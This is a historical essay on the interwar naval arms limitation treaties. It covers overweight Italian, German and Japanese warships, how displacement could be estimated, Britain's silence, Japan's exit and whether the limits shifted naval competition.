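The *Zaras* show how much a navy could gain from an extra thousand tons or so. Their side belt was 5.9 inches thick, against 2.8 inches on the earlier *Trento*, and their deck was thicker too. Italian designers freed part of the weight for this armor lawfully, by accepting a speed of 32 knots instead of 36. This reduced engine power from 150,000 horsepower to 95,000 and saved about 1,100 tons, at 45 pounds per horsepower. The finished ships were also 1,000 to 1,400 tons heavier than the *Trento*. By this rough estimate, exceeding the limit contributed about as much to the better protection as giving up four knots did.

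In August 1936 the *Gorizia*, one of the four *Zaras*, was returning from a visit to Germany when a tank of aviation fuel exploded aboard near Tangier. The damage was serious, and on 25 August the ship put into the British base at Gibraltar for temporary repairs. British officials examined it in dry dock and concluded that it displaced more than 10,000 tons. The ship left two weeks later, and Britain lodged no formal complaint.

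A dry dock gave them an unusually good opportunity because, once it is empty, anyone can measure the shape of the hull below the waterline, which an observer on a quay cannot see. Dockyard staff also need to know how deep a ship floats and how its weight is distributed before they can settle it safely on the blocks. For a ship of the *Gorizia*'s length and beam, each foot of draught represents about 800 tons, so an excess of 1,700 tons would have made it float about two feet too deep. A competent naval architect who knew how much fuel was aboard would almost certainly have noticed.

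Britain probably stayed silent more because of politics than because it doubted the evidence. Italy had just conquered Ethiopia, and Britain was trying to repair relations. The Washington treaty had only four months left, and Britain wanted Italy to join the new one. Italy did so in December 1938 (Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1938)). By then the battleship limit had risen to 45,000 tons, and the *Littorios* were within it.

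### Estimating displacement from outside

Without a dry dock, a foreign navy had to estimate a ship's weight from its dimensions and its fullness, the share of the box around the underwater hull that the hull itself fills. With 35 cubic feet of seawater to the ton:

displacement in tons = length × beam × draught × fullness ÷ 35

The German memorandum allows this calculation to be done for the *Bismarck* with both draughts. The real weight and dimensions imply a fullness of 0.548:

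41,700 × 35 ÷ (791 × 118 × 28.5) ≈ 0.548

With the same fullness and the declared draught, the formula gives:

791 × 118 × 25.9 × 0.548 ÷ 35 ≈ 37,900 tons

The declared dimensions were therefore too large for the declared weight, because the German navy had not reduced the declared draught enough to make the figures fit the real hull. British analysts could not detect this because they did not know the hull's fullness. They could only calculate that a 35,000-ton ship with the declared dimensions would have a fullness of 0.506. This was slim for a battleship but within the usual range of a half to two-thirds, and almost exactly the same as the fullness calculated from the declared figures for the *Scharnhorst*.

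The estimate depends heavily on that one unknown number:

| Assumed fullness | With the declared draught of 25.9 feet | With the real draught of 28.5 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 34,500 tons | 38,000 tons |
| 0.55 | 38,000 tons | 41,800 tons |
| 0.60 | 41,400 tons | 45,600 tons |

The declared draught was just about plausible for a ship of 35,000 tons. At the real draught, even a very slim hull would have been 3,000 tons over the limit. A reliable measurement of draught would therefore have been strong evidence of cheating, even without knowing the hull's exact shape.

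Such a measurement was hard to get because standard displacement excluded fuel. Each foot of the *Bismarck*'s draught corresponded to nearly 1,900 tons, so fuel, reserve water and other loads could add several feet. The excess would have been most obvious at full load, when the ship drew more than 34 feet. A ship with the declared draught would have needed about 15,000 tons of fuel and water to sit that deep, far more than any battleship of the time carried. But the *Bismarck* was not ready for sea until after the war had begun.

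### British doubts

In July 1936 Germany told the Admiralty that its new "Battleship F", the future *Bismarck*, would be 118 feet wide but draw only 26 feet. According to Weapons and Warfare, Britain's director of naval construction concluded that the ship was meant mainly for the shallow Baltic, for use against the Soviet Union, and some senior officers agreed. The conclusion was reasonable given the false figures, and it was partly true, since Raeder later testified that the navy had made its battleships wide to keep their draught down. The need to use German rivers made the false draught more believable.

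Some officers in the Naval Intelligence Division, however, thought by early 1937 that Germany was probably lying and that the ship was larger, deeper and meant for the open ocean. Historian Joseph Maiolo's *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (1996) examines how the Admiralty's technical intelligence assessed German ships. The title quotes the sceptics' view, but they did not persuade the navy as a whole. Weapons and Warfare reports that, until after the war, the British believed the *Bismarck* was about the same size as their new *King George V* class. The German ship was nearly 9,000 tons heavier when fully loaded.

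The sceptics' warnings did not always reach ministers. In December 1936 Captain Thomas Troubridge, the naval attaché in Berlin, wrote that Germany would eventually abandon the naval agreement, as it had others, but not yet. That sentence was missing from the version sent to the Foreign Office, possibly because the ambassador thought an attaché should keep to naval matters. After the *Bismarck*'s launch in February 1939, a British diplomat in Hamburg judged that the ship was floating much deeper than it should. Draught was the right thing to check, but by then Hitler was about to end the agreement.

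In public, the British government treated the exchange of information as genuine. In April 1938, two months after the German navy compared its real and declared tonnages, a member of Parliament asked the navy minister, Duff Cooper, whether the Germans told Britain what they were building. He said they did (Hansard (1938)).

The public began to question the *Bismarck*'s size only after British ships sank it in May 1941. The Daily Express (1941) noted how much damage it had taken and suggested that Germany might have been deceiving Britain since 1937. A British officer who took part in the chase reportedly said that it looked like a ship of about 50,000 tons. The newspaper article *Bismarck's Tonnage* (National Library of New Zealand) dismissed his estimate on the grounds that nobody could judge a ship's displacement from its appearance at sea. The estimate was close to the ship's fully loaded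 weight of 50,900 tons, but the objection was sound, and a guess like his would not have been enough to accuse a government of breaking a treaty.

### Why Britain did not protest

Navy General Board attributes Britain's silence mainly to a lack of proof. Accusing a government of false declarations meant accusing it of breaking international law, with consequences well beyond naval affairs, and Britain did not have the solid evidence this required. This is a good explanation for Britain's silence about the *Bismarck* in 1937, when the Admiralty had little except dimensions supplied by Germany, but not for its silence about the *Gorizia*, whose hull British officials had examined.

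Weapons and Warfare puts more weight on politics. Neville Chamberlain's government hoped to reach a settlement with Hitler, so proof of cheating would have been unwelcome. It would also have been expensive, because Britain would have had to build more in response. The article also suggests that the British preferred to play fair and assumed that others would. This is less convincing, because the Royal Navy had left 2,870 tons of water out of the *Nelson*'s declared weight and tried to hide it.

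The Admiralty had reasons to keep the agreement. In December 1934 Captain Edward King, the head of its Plans Division, studied which kind of German fleet would be most dangerous and concluded that it would be one of pocket battleships, cruisers and submarines built to attack merchant shipping. A smaller copy of the British fleet would be the easiest to defeat, and the 1935 agreement encouraged this by applying the ratio to each type of ship. Maiolo argues in his 1998 book, *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany*, that Britain gained from this. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises the book as arguing that Hitler helped Britain by ignoring his naval staff's advice. If Maiolo is right, Britain could tolerate a few thousand extra tons on each German battleship in return for a German fleet it thought it could beat.

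Britain also had few ways to respond. The agreements set no penalty for a false declaration, so its main option was to build larger ships. But the navy had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, before most of the doubts about the *Bismarck* arose, and its home dockyards could not take a ship more than 110 feet wide. A protest might have ended an agreement that the Admiralty valued, and it would not have given Britain a better battleship for several years.

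Germany had been sending Britain false figures for more than three years when Hitler ended the 1935 agreement in April 1939. The German note, in WW2DB's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*, also ended the exchange of information, on the grounds that it depended on "open confidence" between the two countries.

### Which limits others could check

Outsiders could check some of the naval limits easily and others hardly at all.

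| Limit | What an outsider needed to know | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Number of large ships | Which hulls were in the shipyards | No hidden capital ship has come to light |
| Scrapping | Whether a ship still had its guns, armour and engines | The powers disposed of the ships they had listed |
| Gun calibre | A close view, a good photograph or an informant | The Americans took years to accept that the *Mogamis* had 8-inch guns |
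| Tons per ship | Draught, fuel aboard and the shape of the hull | Japan, Germany and Italy all understated weights |

A battleship spent years in a shipyard among thousands of workers, so its existence was hard to hide. Small vessels were easier to conceal. Germany had secretly prepared to build submarines, which the Treaty of Versailles banned, and did not tell the British naval attaché until April 1935 that it had begun twelve of them.

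Scrapping a ship was easy to check because it was visible and hard to reverse. Partial disarmament gave less certainty because it could be undone. Japan removed armour and guns from the battleship *Hiei* under the 1930 treaty and kept it for training, but began rebuilding it for battle in late 1936, as the treaties expired.

The difficulty of checking each ship's tonnage also made limits on total tonnage harder to verify. The 1930 treaty limited Japan to twelve heavy cruisers as well as a fixed total tonnage, so Japan could not build a thirteenth by understating their weight. The agreement with Germany set no limit on the number of ships. British attachés could count German battleships and cruisers, but they had to rely on weights supplied by Germany to work out whether its fleet was within 35 per cent of Britain's tonnage.

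## The end of the limits, 1934 to 1939

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended it for all five powers two years later. Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty in 1936 and had twice relaxed its limits by mid-1938.

### Why Japan left

The Japanese navy had been split over the limits since the Washington conference. The Treaty Faction, strongest in the Navy Ministry, agreed with Kato Tomosaburo that Japan could not afford an arms race with the United States. Kato Kanji led the Fleet Faction, which was strongest in the Naval General Staff and considered the ratio an insult and a danger. Kato Tomosaburo died in 1923, and the Treaty Faction never found another leader with his authority.

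The 1930 London treaty turned this split into a constitutional quarrel. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, accepted the terms against the advice of Kato Kanji, the navy's chief of staff. Kato's supporters argued that the emperor alone commanded the navy, so a cabinet could not fix its size without the staff's consent. Hamaguchi won, but he had to promise the navy more money. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died in 1931. Naval officers murdered a later prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932. Hall finds that during 1933 the navy forced out the senior officers who had backed the government over the treaty. New regulations gave the chief of staff the final say over the size of the fleet, so the cabinet could no longer overrule the navy.

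In September 1931 the Japanese army had begun to seize Manchuria from China. This broke the Nine-Power Treaty, another agreement from the Washington conference, in which Japan had promised to respect China's territory. The United States refused to recognise the conquest, and when the League of Nations condemned it in 1933, Japan announced that it would leave the League. Japanese officers now had more reason to expect a war with the United States.

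The naval limits also restrained Japan far more than the United States. At the end of 1933 Japan was only 600 tons below its limits, while the United States was 157,280 tons below, and Hall judges that the two fleets were effectively equal. But President Franklin Roosevelt had just used a job-creation fund to pay for 32 warships, and in March 1934 Congress authorised 102 more by 1942. This building was lawful, and if Japan kept to the treaty, its fleet would fall from near equality to the 60 or 70 per cent of American strength it had agreed to.

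The Japanese navy's demands grew quickly. In 1932 Japan asked for a battleship ratio of 11 to 8, or 73 per cent. A year later Kato Kanji demanded equality as the right of every independent nation. In June 1934 every officer ranked captain or above signed a petition against the Washington treaty.

### Notice and walkout

American, British and Japanese delegates held talks in London from October 1934. Japan proposed a "common upper limit", a single total that any navy could build up to. It also wanted to abolish battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, which it called offensive, but keep submarines, which it called defensive. This arrangement would have suited a country that expected an American fleet to cross the Pacific.

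In a statement to the Senate, reproduced on ibiblio, the American government objected that the plan would change the 5-5-3 ratio to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5, and that equal fleets would give Japan superiority. The planners' old assumption was that an attacker needed a fleet about 50 per cent stronger than the defender's. By that measure, an American fleet equal to Japan's would have had only about two-thirds of the strength it needed to attack across the Pacific.

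The Americans wanted all navies to shrink by 20 per cent and keep the existing ratio. They saw little reason to compromise, because they were confident of outbuilding Japan if the treaty ended. The British offered Japan equality in name if it would declare a building programme close to the old ratio. When Japan refused, the British suggested that it could gain on Britain after 1942 if it held back until then. They did not tell the Americans about this offer. The Japanese delegates discussed the details, but Tokyo would not accept any binding promise to keep a smaller navy.

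The Japanese navy rejoiced at the news of the decision to end the treaty. According to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934), senior officers sent the news by wireless to every squadron commander and naval base. The ambassador in Washington delivered the formal notice with a covering note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, which denied any intention of "naval aggrandisement". But the naval staff had already asked its designers for a battleship with 18-inch guns in October, as the London talks began.

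In a telegram that December, the US State Department advised against blaming Japan for leaving the naval treaty, which it had a legal right to do. Japan had instead acted illegally by violating the Nine-Power Treaty.

The five powers met again in London on 9 December 1935. Japan would discuss nothing else until the others accepted the common upper limit. It would let Britain exceed the limit because of Britain's wider responsibilities, but insisted on parity with the United States. Papers Past's *Impasse Reached* reported that on 15 January 1936 Admiral Nagano Osami repeated the proposal, the other delegates explained their objections, and the Japanese withdrew from the conference. In Papers Past's *The Withdrawal*, the British naval journalist Hector Bywater predicted that the United States would now complete its building programme and have the world's greatest navy by 1942.

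Italy stayed to the end of the conference but did not sign, because the League had imposed sanctions on it for invading Ethiopia. Its ambassador told the British privately that Mussolini had no objection to the limits themselves. The Washington treaty and almost all of the 1930 treaty expired on 31 December 1936.

### The French breach

France exceeded its battleship allowance before the treaty expired, and did so openly. The *Dunkerque* and its sister *Strasbourg* had used 53,000 of the 70,000 tons that France could begin during the building holiday. In June 1934 Italy announced two battleships of 35,000 tons. The British tried to persuade France not to reply with ships of the same size, but in October 1935 it began the *Richelieu*:

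26,500 + 26,500 + 35,000 = 88,000 tons

Together, France's first three ships exceeded its allowance by 18,000 tons. France began a fourth, the *Jean Bart*, on 12 December 1936, nineteen days before the treaty expired. This raised the excess to 53,000 tons.

When Britain objected, France replied that the British had already undercut the system by making their own naval agreement with Germany in June 1935. This answer was legally weak, because that agreement did not alter France's obligations under the Washington treaty, but it was much stronger strategically. The French fleet had been about 175,000 tons larger than Italy's, a margin greater than the 108,000 tons that Versailles allowed Germany. Under the new agreement Germany could build about 400,000 tons, and France could no longer match Germany and Italy together.

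### The 1936 treaty

Britain, France and the United States signed the new treaty on 25 March 1936, and it was to last until the end of 1942. It limited the size and guns of each new ship but not the total tonnage of any navy.

| | 1922 and 1930 treaties | 1936 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Total tonnage | fixed for most types of ship | no limit |
| Largest capital ship | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns |
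| Largest carrier | 27,000 tons (33,000 for up to two), 8-inch guns | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| Largest new cruiser | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| Smallest ordinary capital ship | no minimum | 17,500 tons, 10-inch guns |

The British wanted battleships of 25,000 tons with 12-inch guns. The Americans refused to accept smaller ships, so the negotiators reduced only the size of the guns.

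The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, left a gap between cruisers and capital ships to prevent hybrids. Any ship above 10,000 tons, or above 8,000 tons with a gun larger than 8 inches, was a capital ship of the ordinary type and had to displace at least 17,500 tons. Because new cruisers were capped at 8,000 tons, signatories could build no surface warship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons except a carrier. These rules prevented them from copying the *Deutschland* or building more treaty cruisers.

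The treaty's other main purpose was to prevent surprise. It introduced yearly programmes and four months' notice of each new ship, terms that Germany later also accepted. If a government made an important change to a design during the four months, the period started again. The British had hoped for programmes covering several years, but doubted that Germany or Japan would agree.

Britain then spent more than a year bringing other navies into the treaty. To get the Soviet Union to sign in July 1937, it had to exempt the Soviet fleet in the Far East and allow 16-inch guns on Soviet battleships. It also accepted seven Soviet cruisers with 7.1-inch guns, which were larger than the treaty allowed. The treaty came into force later that month.

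### From 14 inches to 16, and from 35,000 tons to 45,000

The signatories knew that Japan might build whatever it liked, so they wrote several ways out into the treaty.

| Article | Trigger | What a signatory could do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A Washington power failed to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937 | Use 16-inch guns |
| 6 | Any country's cruiser building threatened the signatory's security | Build cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns |
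| 25 | A country outside the treaty authorised, built or bought a ship above the limits | Exceed the limits on size and guns, after notice and consultation |
| 26 | Some other change of circumstances threatened its security | Change its building programme for that year |

The 14-inch gun limit was the first to lapse. Britain planned a formal appeal to Tokyo to accept it, according to the US State Department, but Japan would not agree and the limit returned to 16 inches in April 1937. By then the British had ordered 14-inch guns for all five ships of the *King George V* class. The Americans had designed the *North Carolina* to take either size. They changed to 16-inch guns before they laid its keel in October, but its armour was meant to resist 14-inch shells.

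The displacement limit was still 35,000 tons. Navy General Board points out that even authoritative books confuse the two steps by saying that the first clause also raised the tonnage. Raising the limit depended on Article 25, and therefore on what Japan was building.

In early 1938 members of Parliament asked about reports of Japanese battleships of 43,000 tons (Hansard, 1938), while Time put the figure at 46,000. Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for information and assurances. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that Japan had refused on 12 February (Hansard, 1938).

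Pierrepont Moffat writes in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* that the US Navy wanted to use Article 25, which would lift the limits for the rest of the treaty's term. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, objected that nobody could certify that Japan had authorised or built an oversized ship. He preferred Article 26, but it covered only a single year's programme.

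Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938) that there was no "completely convincing evidence" against Japan, but argued that Japan's refusal to give information was itself a threat to American security. The French could not confirm the reports either. Johnson wrote in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that they warned larger battleships would have grave consequences for France. He added that the Japanese ambassador in London had privately asked what assurances would satisfy the three governments, but nothing came of this.

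Britain and the United States gave notice under Article 25 on 31 March. The Americans wanted a new limit of at least 45,000 tons. The British wanted about 40,000, because their home dockyards could not take a wider ship, but thought they could accept 43,000 if pressed. On 30 June, after the three months the treaty required, the three governments agreed on 45,000 tons. The Americans used the full limit for each ship of the *Iowa* class, while the British designed the *Lion* class at about 40,550 tons. France promised to stay at 35,000 unless another European power went higher, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*.

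### The ships

| | *King George V* | *North Carolina* | *Richelieu* | *Yamato* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | Britain | United States | France | Japan |
| Begun | January 1937 | October 1937 | October 1935 | November 1937 |
| Declared standard tons | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 | none |
| Real standard tons | about 36,700 | about 36,600 | about 37,250 | about 64,000 |
| Main guns | ten 14-inch | nine 16-inch | eight 15-inch | nine 18.1-inch |
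| Weight of one salvo, pounds | 15,900 | 24,300 | 15,600 | 29,000 |
| Thickest side belt | 15 inches | 12 inches | 13 inches | 16 inches |

The British, American and French ships were 5 to 6 per cent heavier than declared, far less than the *Bismarck*'s 19 per cent. They were also within the new limit of 45,000 tons when finished in 1940 and 1941.

The *Yamato* was about three-quarters heavier than the *North Carolina*, though its salvo was only a fifth heavier. Much of the extra weight went into armour. Japanese planners could not match the Americans in numbers, so they wanted each ship to be stronger than any American battleship. They expected the Panama Canal to limit the size of American battleships, which had to fit through locks 110 feet wide. The *Yamato* was 128 feet wide.

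The secrecy worked well. The navy built the *Yamato* behind screens, gave its guns a false official calibre of about 16 inches, and hid part of the cost by budgeting for three destroyers it never meant to build. Foreign estimates of 43,000 to 46,000 tons were about 30 per cent too low. Published weights still differ. Hall gives 66,000 tons and Navy General Board more than 69,000, though the second figure is close to the ship's weight on trials with some of its fuel aboard.

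Hall also says the *Yamato*'s keel was laid around the end of 1934, which would mean the ship breached the Washington treaty. The usual date is 4 November 1937, ten months after the treaty expired. By then Japan was free to build a ship of any size and had no duty to report it.

### Evasion or politics

Cheating was common by 1936, but it explains little of the limits' collapse. The Fleet Faction complained about the ratio and about American ships that the treaty allowed, not about false declarations. Japan's overweight cruisers had brought it close to 70 per cent of the American allowance in that class, but it still left the treaty. A navy could not reach parity by hiding a thousand tons or so in each cruiser.

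Cheating did not drive the other powers out either. Britain had examined the overweight *Gorizia* in dry dock and still wanted Italy's signature. The strongest evidence that cheating mattered is the 1938 increase in the battleship limit to 45,000 tons, which followed directly from suspicion that Japan was building oversized ships. But Japan was outside the treaties by then, so its ships broke no limit.

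Hall puts some of the blame on the treaties, because the ratio weakened the Japanese politicians who had defended it. The quarrel of 1930 supports this. However, the Depression and the conquest of Manchuria would probably have strengthened the nationalists even without a naval treaty. A better ratio might have helped the Treaty Faction in 1930, but by 1934 it was probably too late, since the Fleet Faction would not accept any ratio.

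### The building surge

| | Capital ships begun, February 1922 to December 1936 | January 1937 to August 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2 | 7 |
| United States | 0 | 4 |
| Japan | 0 | 2 |
| France | 4 | 1 |
| Italy | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 16 |

The five Washington powers began twice as many capital ships in 32 months as they had in the previous fifteen years, though they never finished four of the new ships. Some of this construction was overdue because the building holiday had postponed the replacement of old battleships.

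British plans had changed before the limits expired. In November 1935 a committee of officials and service chiefs recommended seven battleships, four carriers and twenty cruisers by 1939, which would at last give the Admiralty its seventy cruisers. Annual spending on new ships would rise from £11 million to more than £36 million. The government adopted the naval programme in full in March 1936, three weeks before it signed the new treaty.

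Japan's 1937 programme included the battleship *Yamato*, its sister *Musashi*, and two carriers of about 25,700 tons each, above the 1936 treaty's limit for carriers. In May 1938 Congress authorised a 20 per cent increase in the American fleet, four years after Roosevelt had proposed a 20 per cent cut. When war began in September 1939, Britain suspended its remaining obligations under the treaty.

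## Whether the limits restrained competition or moved it

The Second World War made the naval treaties look naive. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, the historian Ernest May describes how later opinions of the treaties followed the politics of arms control. In the late 1940s, sceptics of international control over nuclear weapons cited them as evidence that any agreement needed strict enforcement. Around 1970, when the United States and the Soviet Union were starting to negotiate over missiles, scholars studied the treaties again for practical lessons. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) conceded that the arms agreements of the period could be cited as precedent for nearly any argument.

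Critics have long argued that the treaty moved competition from battleships to other warships. Stephen Roskill, the Royal Navy's official historian, wrote that the Washington conference had ensured a large increase in the size and armament of cruisers. The political scientist Hedley Bull argued in 1973 that limits on battleships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines, and that a treaty covering only intercontinental nuclear weapons could have a similar effect. Michael Krepon wrote on Arms Control Wonk in 2012 that the treaty had "re-channeled" competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, making the building holiday a fiction. In 2022 Costlow concluded more generally that arms control usually shifts competition into whatever it leaves uncontrolled.

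Other writers judge the treaties more favourably. Hall credits the 1930 treaty with preventing a cruiser race between Britain and the United States. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, Jordan does not think the 1922 treaty was a disaster for any of the five powers. A 2010 U.S. Naval Institute history reports that historians now generally agree that the limits reduced defence spending and improved international relations, and that naval officers went on competing in ship design and tactics.

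These judgements differ partly because "competition moved" can mean several things. It can mean that navies built other ships because they could not build battleships, and there is good evidence that they did, especially in Japan. It can also mean that navies put as much effort into those ships as the treaty had saved, but there is little evidence of this. Or it can mean that those ships were as dangerous as the battleships would have been, which depends on the kind of danger.

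### Building other ships instead

Japan is the clearest case of competition moving to other types of ship. Asada, quoted by Costlow, finds that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships. In Goldstein and Maurer, Maurer defends the treaty against many of its critics but sees considerable merit in the argument that competition moved. He writes that Japan and France built cruisers and submarines to make up for their low battleship ratios. The treaty also accounts for the size and guns of the fifty 8-inch cruisers that the five powers and Australia began by the end of 1930.

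The argument works less well for France and Italy. From 1927 each could have begun battleships totalling up to 70,000 tons, but France did not start one until December 1932, and Italy waited until 1934. Between 1927 and the end of 1932, France began four treaty cruisers and 24 large destroyers. A navy that built small ships only because it could not build battleships would have used its battleship allowance first. France and Italy were short of money and preparing for a war in the Mediterranean, and they would probably have built many of the same ships even without the limits.

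Some of the effort stayed in battleships, because the treaty let navies improve the protection of their old ships. Goldrick (2011) finds that the United States spent over 50% more than Britain, in real terms, on renewing a battleship force of the same size. Hoffman, a US Marine officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, writes that the US Navy's General Board put battleship modernisation first in its budget requests and new carriers last.

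Krepon goes too far in calling the building holiday a "fiction". The five powers had begun dozens of battleships in the ten years before the treaty. After Britain began the *Nelson* and *Rodney* in December 1922, none of the five began another for ten years.

### How much money and tonnage moved

The treaty's preamble, in Harding and Hughes, lists "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament" as one of its aims. Total naval spending is a fair test of whether it did so, because it includes spending on cruisers, submarines and aircraft. Hoffman points out that American naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level, but 1918 was a war year, so a comparison with 1921, the last year before the treaty, is more useful. The figures below are rounded from government accounts. The American fiscal year ended in June of the year shown, and the British and Japanese fiscal years began in April.

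| | 1921 | 1923 | 1928 | Change, 1921 to 1928 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $650 million | $333 million | $331 million | −49% |
| Britain | £81 million | £54 million | £57 million | −30% |
| Japan | 480 million yen | 275 million yen | 268 million yen | −44% |

If navies had put everything they saved on battleships into other ships, these totals would not have fallen so far or stayed down for so long. But the treaty did not cause the whole reduction. All three governments were already under pressure to economise, and American spending had fallen by about two-thirds between 1919 and 1921 as the wartime navy shrank. British retail prices also fell by about a quarter between 1921 and 1928, so Britain's real spending hardly changed. However, Britain had spent very little on new battleships in 1921, so its savings were mostly the cost of ships it would otherwise have begun.

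As a second test, the next table compares the tonnage of the new capital ships that the three largest navies gave up in 1922 with that of the battleships and 8-inch cruisers they began by the end of 1930. The British figures include Australia's two cruisers. The cruiser figures are nominal, so they leave out the extra weight of the Japanese ships.

| | New capital ships given up, tons | Battleships begun, tons | 8-inch cruisers begun, tons |
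|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 553,000 | 0 | 110,000 |
| British Empire | 172,000 | 67,000 | 147,000 |
| Japan | 255,000 | 0 | 108,000 |
| Total | 980,000 | 67,000 | 365,000 |

The three navies gave up 913,000 tons of capital ships, after subtracting the tonnage of the *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Even if every cruiser was a substitute for a battleship, the cruisers replaced only 40 per cent of that tonnage. Four of the abandoned capital ships became carriers, which counted as about 120,000 tons under the treaty. Including these carriers raises the share to 53 per cent.

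Japan came closest to moving all its effort from capital ships to smaller vessels. By 1930 it had 24 *Fubuki*-class destroyers built, under construction or planned, totalling 42,000 tons, and about 78,000 tons of submarines. Together with the cruisers, these come to 228,000 tons, or 89 per cent of the tonnage of the unfinished capital ships it gave up. But Japan had also planned eight more capital ships of over 40,000 tons each, and including them lowers the share to about 40 per cent. Japan had been building destroyers and submarines before the treaty, so not all of this tonnage was a response to it.

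Construction costs give an estimate of how much of Britain's savings on battleships would have paid for its cruisers. The *Nelson* cost about £7.5 million, or £225 a ton. At that rate, each of the 43,000-ton ships Britain gave up would have cost about £9.7 million. The thirteen 8-inch cruisers that the Royal Navy began by 1930 cost about £27 million in total, with the eleven large ones at £2.14 million each and the two small ones at £1.8 million each.

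| Capital ships built without a treaty | Cost | Saving, after paying for the *Nelson* and *Rodney* | Cruisers as a share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £39 million | £24 million | 114% |
| 8 | £77 million | £62 million | 43% |
| 12 | £116 million | £101 million | 27% |

Britain's spending on cruisers exceeded the treaty's whole saving if it would otherwise have built only the four ships it had already planned in detail, but came to less than half the saving if it would have built the eight to twelve that the Cabinet had reluctantly accepted. These shares are upper limits, since Britain would have needed some new cruisers anyway. Hall concludes that nobody can measure the real savings, because nobody knows what the navy would have asked for or what governments would have let it build. That is true of the exact sum, but Britain seems unlikely to have moved as much money into cruisers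 as the treaty saved, since only the four-ship programme gives that result.

### How dangerous the other ships were

In 1921 admirals would have judged the danger by the number of heavy guns. The capital ships that the three navies gave up would have carried 224 16-inch guns, and the *Nelson* and *Rodney* restored 18 of them. The 38 cruisers in the tonnage table carried 321 8-inch guns. A 16-inch shell weighs about eight times as much as an 8-inch one:

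321 ÷ 8 ≈ 40

The cruisers could therefore fire the same weight of shell in a single salvo as about forty 16-inch guns, or a fifth of what the treaty removed. Even if the 8-inch guns fired twice as fast, they would have made up less than half the loss, and their shells could not penetrate a battleship's main armour, so by this measure the treaty removed most of the danger.

For a few years, the political danger moved from battleships to cruisers. The quarrel over cruisers at Geneva in 1927 brought relations between Britain and the United States to what Hall calls their lowest point. *Sunken Treaties* (Goldman 1994) distinguishes arms control that is part of a wider political settlement from purely technical limits, a distinction that fits the contrast between 1922 and 1927. The Washington conference also replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, which had worried the Americans, with a pact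 among four powers. At Geneva, the delegates argued about tonnage and guns but left their dispute over blockades unsettled. The London treaty then limited cruisers too, and Hall thinks it stopped the two countries just as they were about to start an arms race.

The danger in an actual war is harder to compare, because some of the effort went into weapons that turned out to be better than battleships. Hall considers battleships effectively obsolete by the time war came, since aircraft and submarines could sink them before they got within range of an enemy fleet. The *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which Japan converted from capital ships it had to give up, were two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. They were by then far more dangerous to the United States than two more old capital ships would have been.

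The United States gained in the same way. Hoffman calls the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* the forerunners of the carriers that won the Pacific war, and argues that they existed only because of the treaty. He thinks the three largest navies would have built more battleships and fewer carriers without it. In 1934, with the end of the limits in sight, the US Navy wanted seven battleships and one carrier. So the treaty pushed money towards more effective weapons, though nobody had intended this and the treaty also limited carriers. This supports Bull's warning about unexpected consequences, but it does not mean the limits left the democracies worse off.

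Some effort also went into technologies that the treaties did not limit by tonnage. Hall finds that ship design changed unusually slowly under the limits, and that the most important advances were in aviation, radar and submarine detection. He suggests that navies may have paid more attention to these because they could not compete in size. This is plausible, but better radios and aircraft engines would have encouraged the same work without a treaty.

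The limits on individual ships also made them less dangerous, even when governments cheated. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) argues that it was better to face a supposedly 10,000-ton cruiser that weighed 12,000 tons than one of 20,000 tons with 10-inch guns. The figures mostly support this. The German heavy cruisers, the worst case, exceeded the limit by about 40 per cent, while the *Yamato*, which Japan began after the limits had expired, exceeded the old battleship maximum by 83 per cent. Japanese designers had already planned a ship with 18-inch guns in 1921, so the treaty delayed guns of that size by about sixteen years.

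### American building below the limits

Some writers accept that the treaties saved money but argue that the democracies suffered for it later. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, write that President Roosevelt kept limiting American shipbuilding to try to draw Japan back into negotiations, even after Japan had walked out in 1936. Japanese leaders took this as weakness and built up a lead. When the United States then ordered a huge fleet, Japan had a reason to attack before the new ships were ready. Costlow quotes a Japanese government document from September 1941 predicting that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the autumn of 1942.

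May lists Robert Kaufman's *Arms Control during the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) among the works that political scientists used to warn against agreements that depend on public opinion to restrain both sides. Voters in Britain and the United States pressed their governments to disarm, but no comparable pressure restrained the Japanese navy after 1932.

Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation to London in 1930, answered this kind of criticism in his 1948 memoirs. He wrote that Congress and the president, with public backing, had prevented warship construction, and that the treaty had not. Stimson was defending his own work, but the figures support him.

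The United States fell behind most clearly in ships that no treaty limited in number. According to Hoffman, by 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers built or under construction, compared with 155,000 for the United States. Japan also had 72 post-war destroyers to the United States' 12. Congress had authorised eight cruisers in 1924 but at first paid for only two, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history. Hoffman adds that President Hoover requested no new ships while in office.

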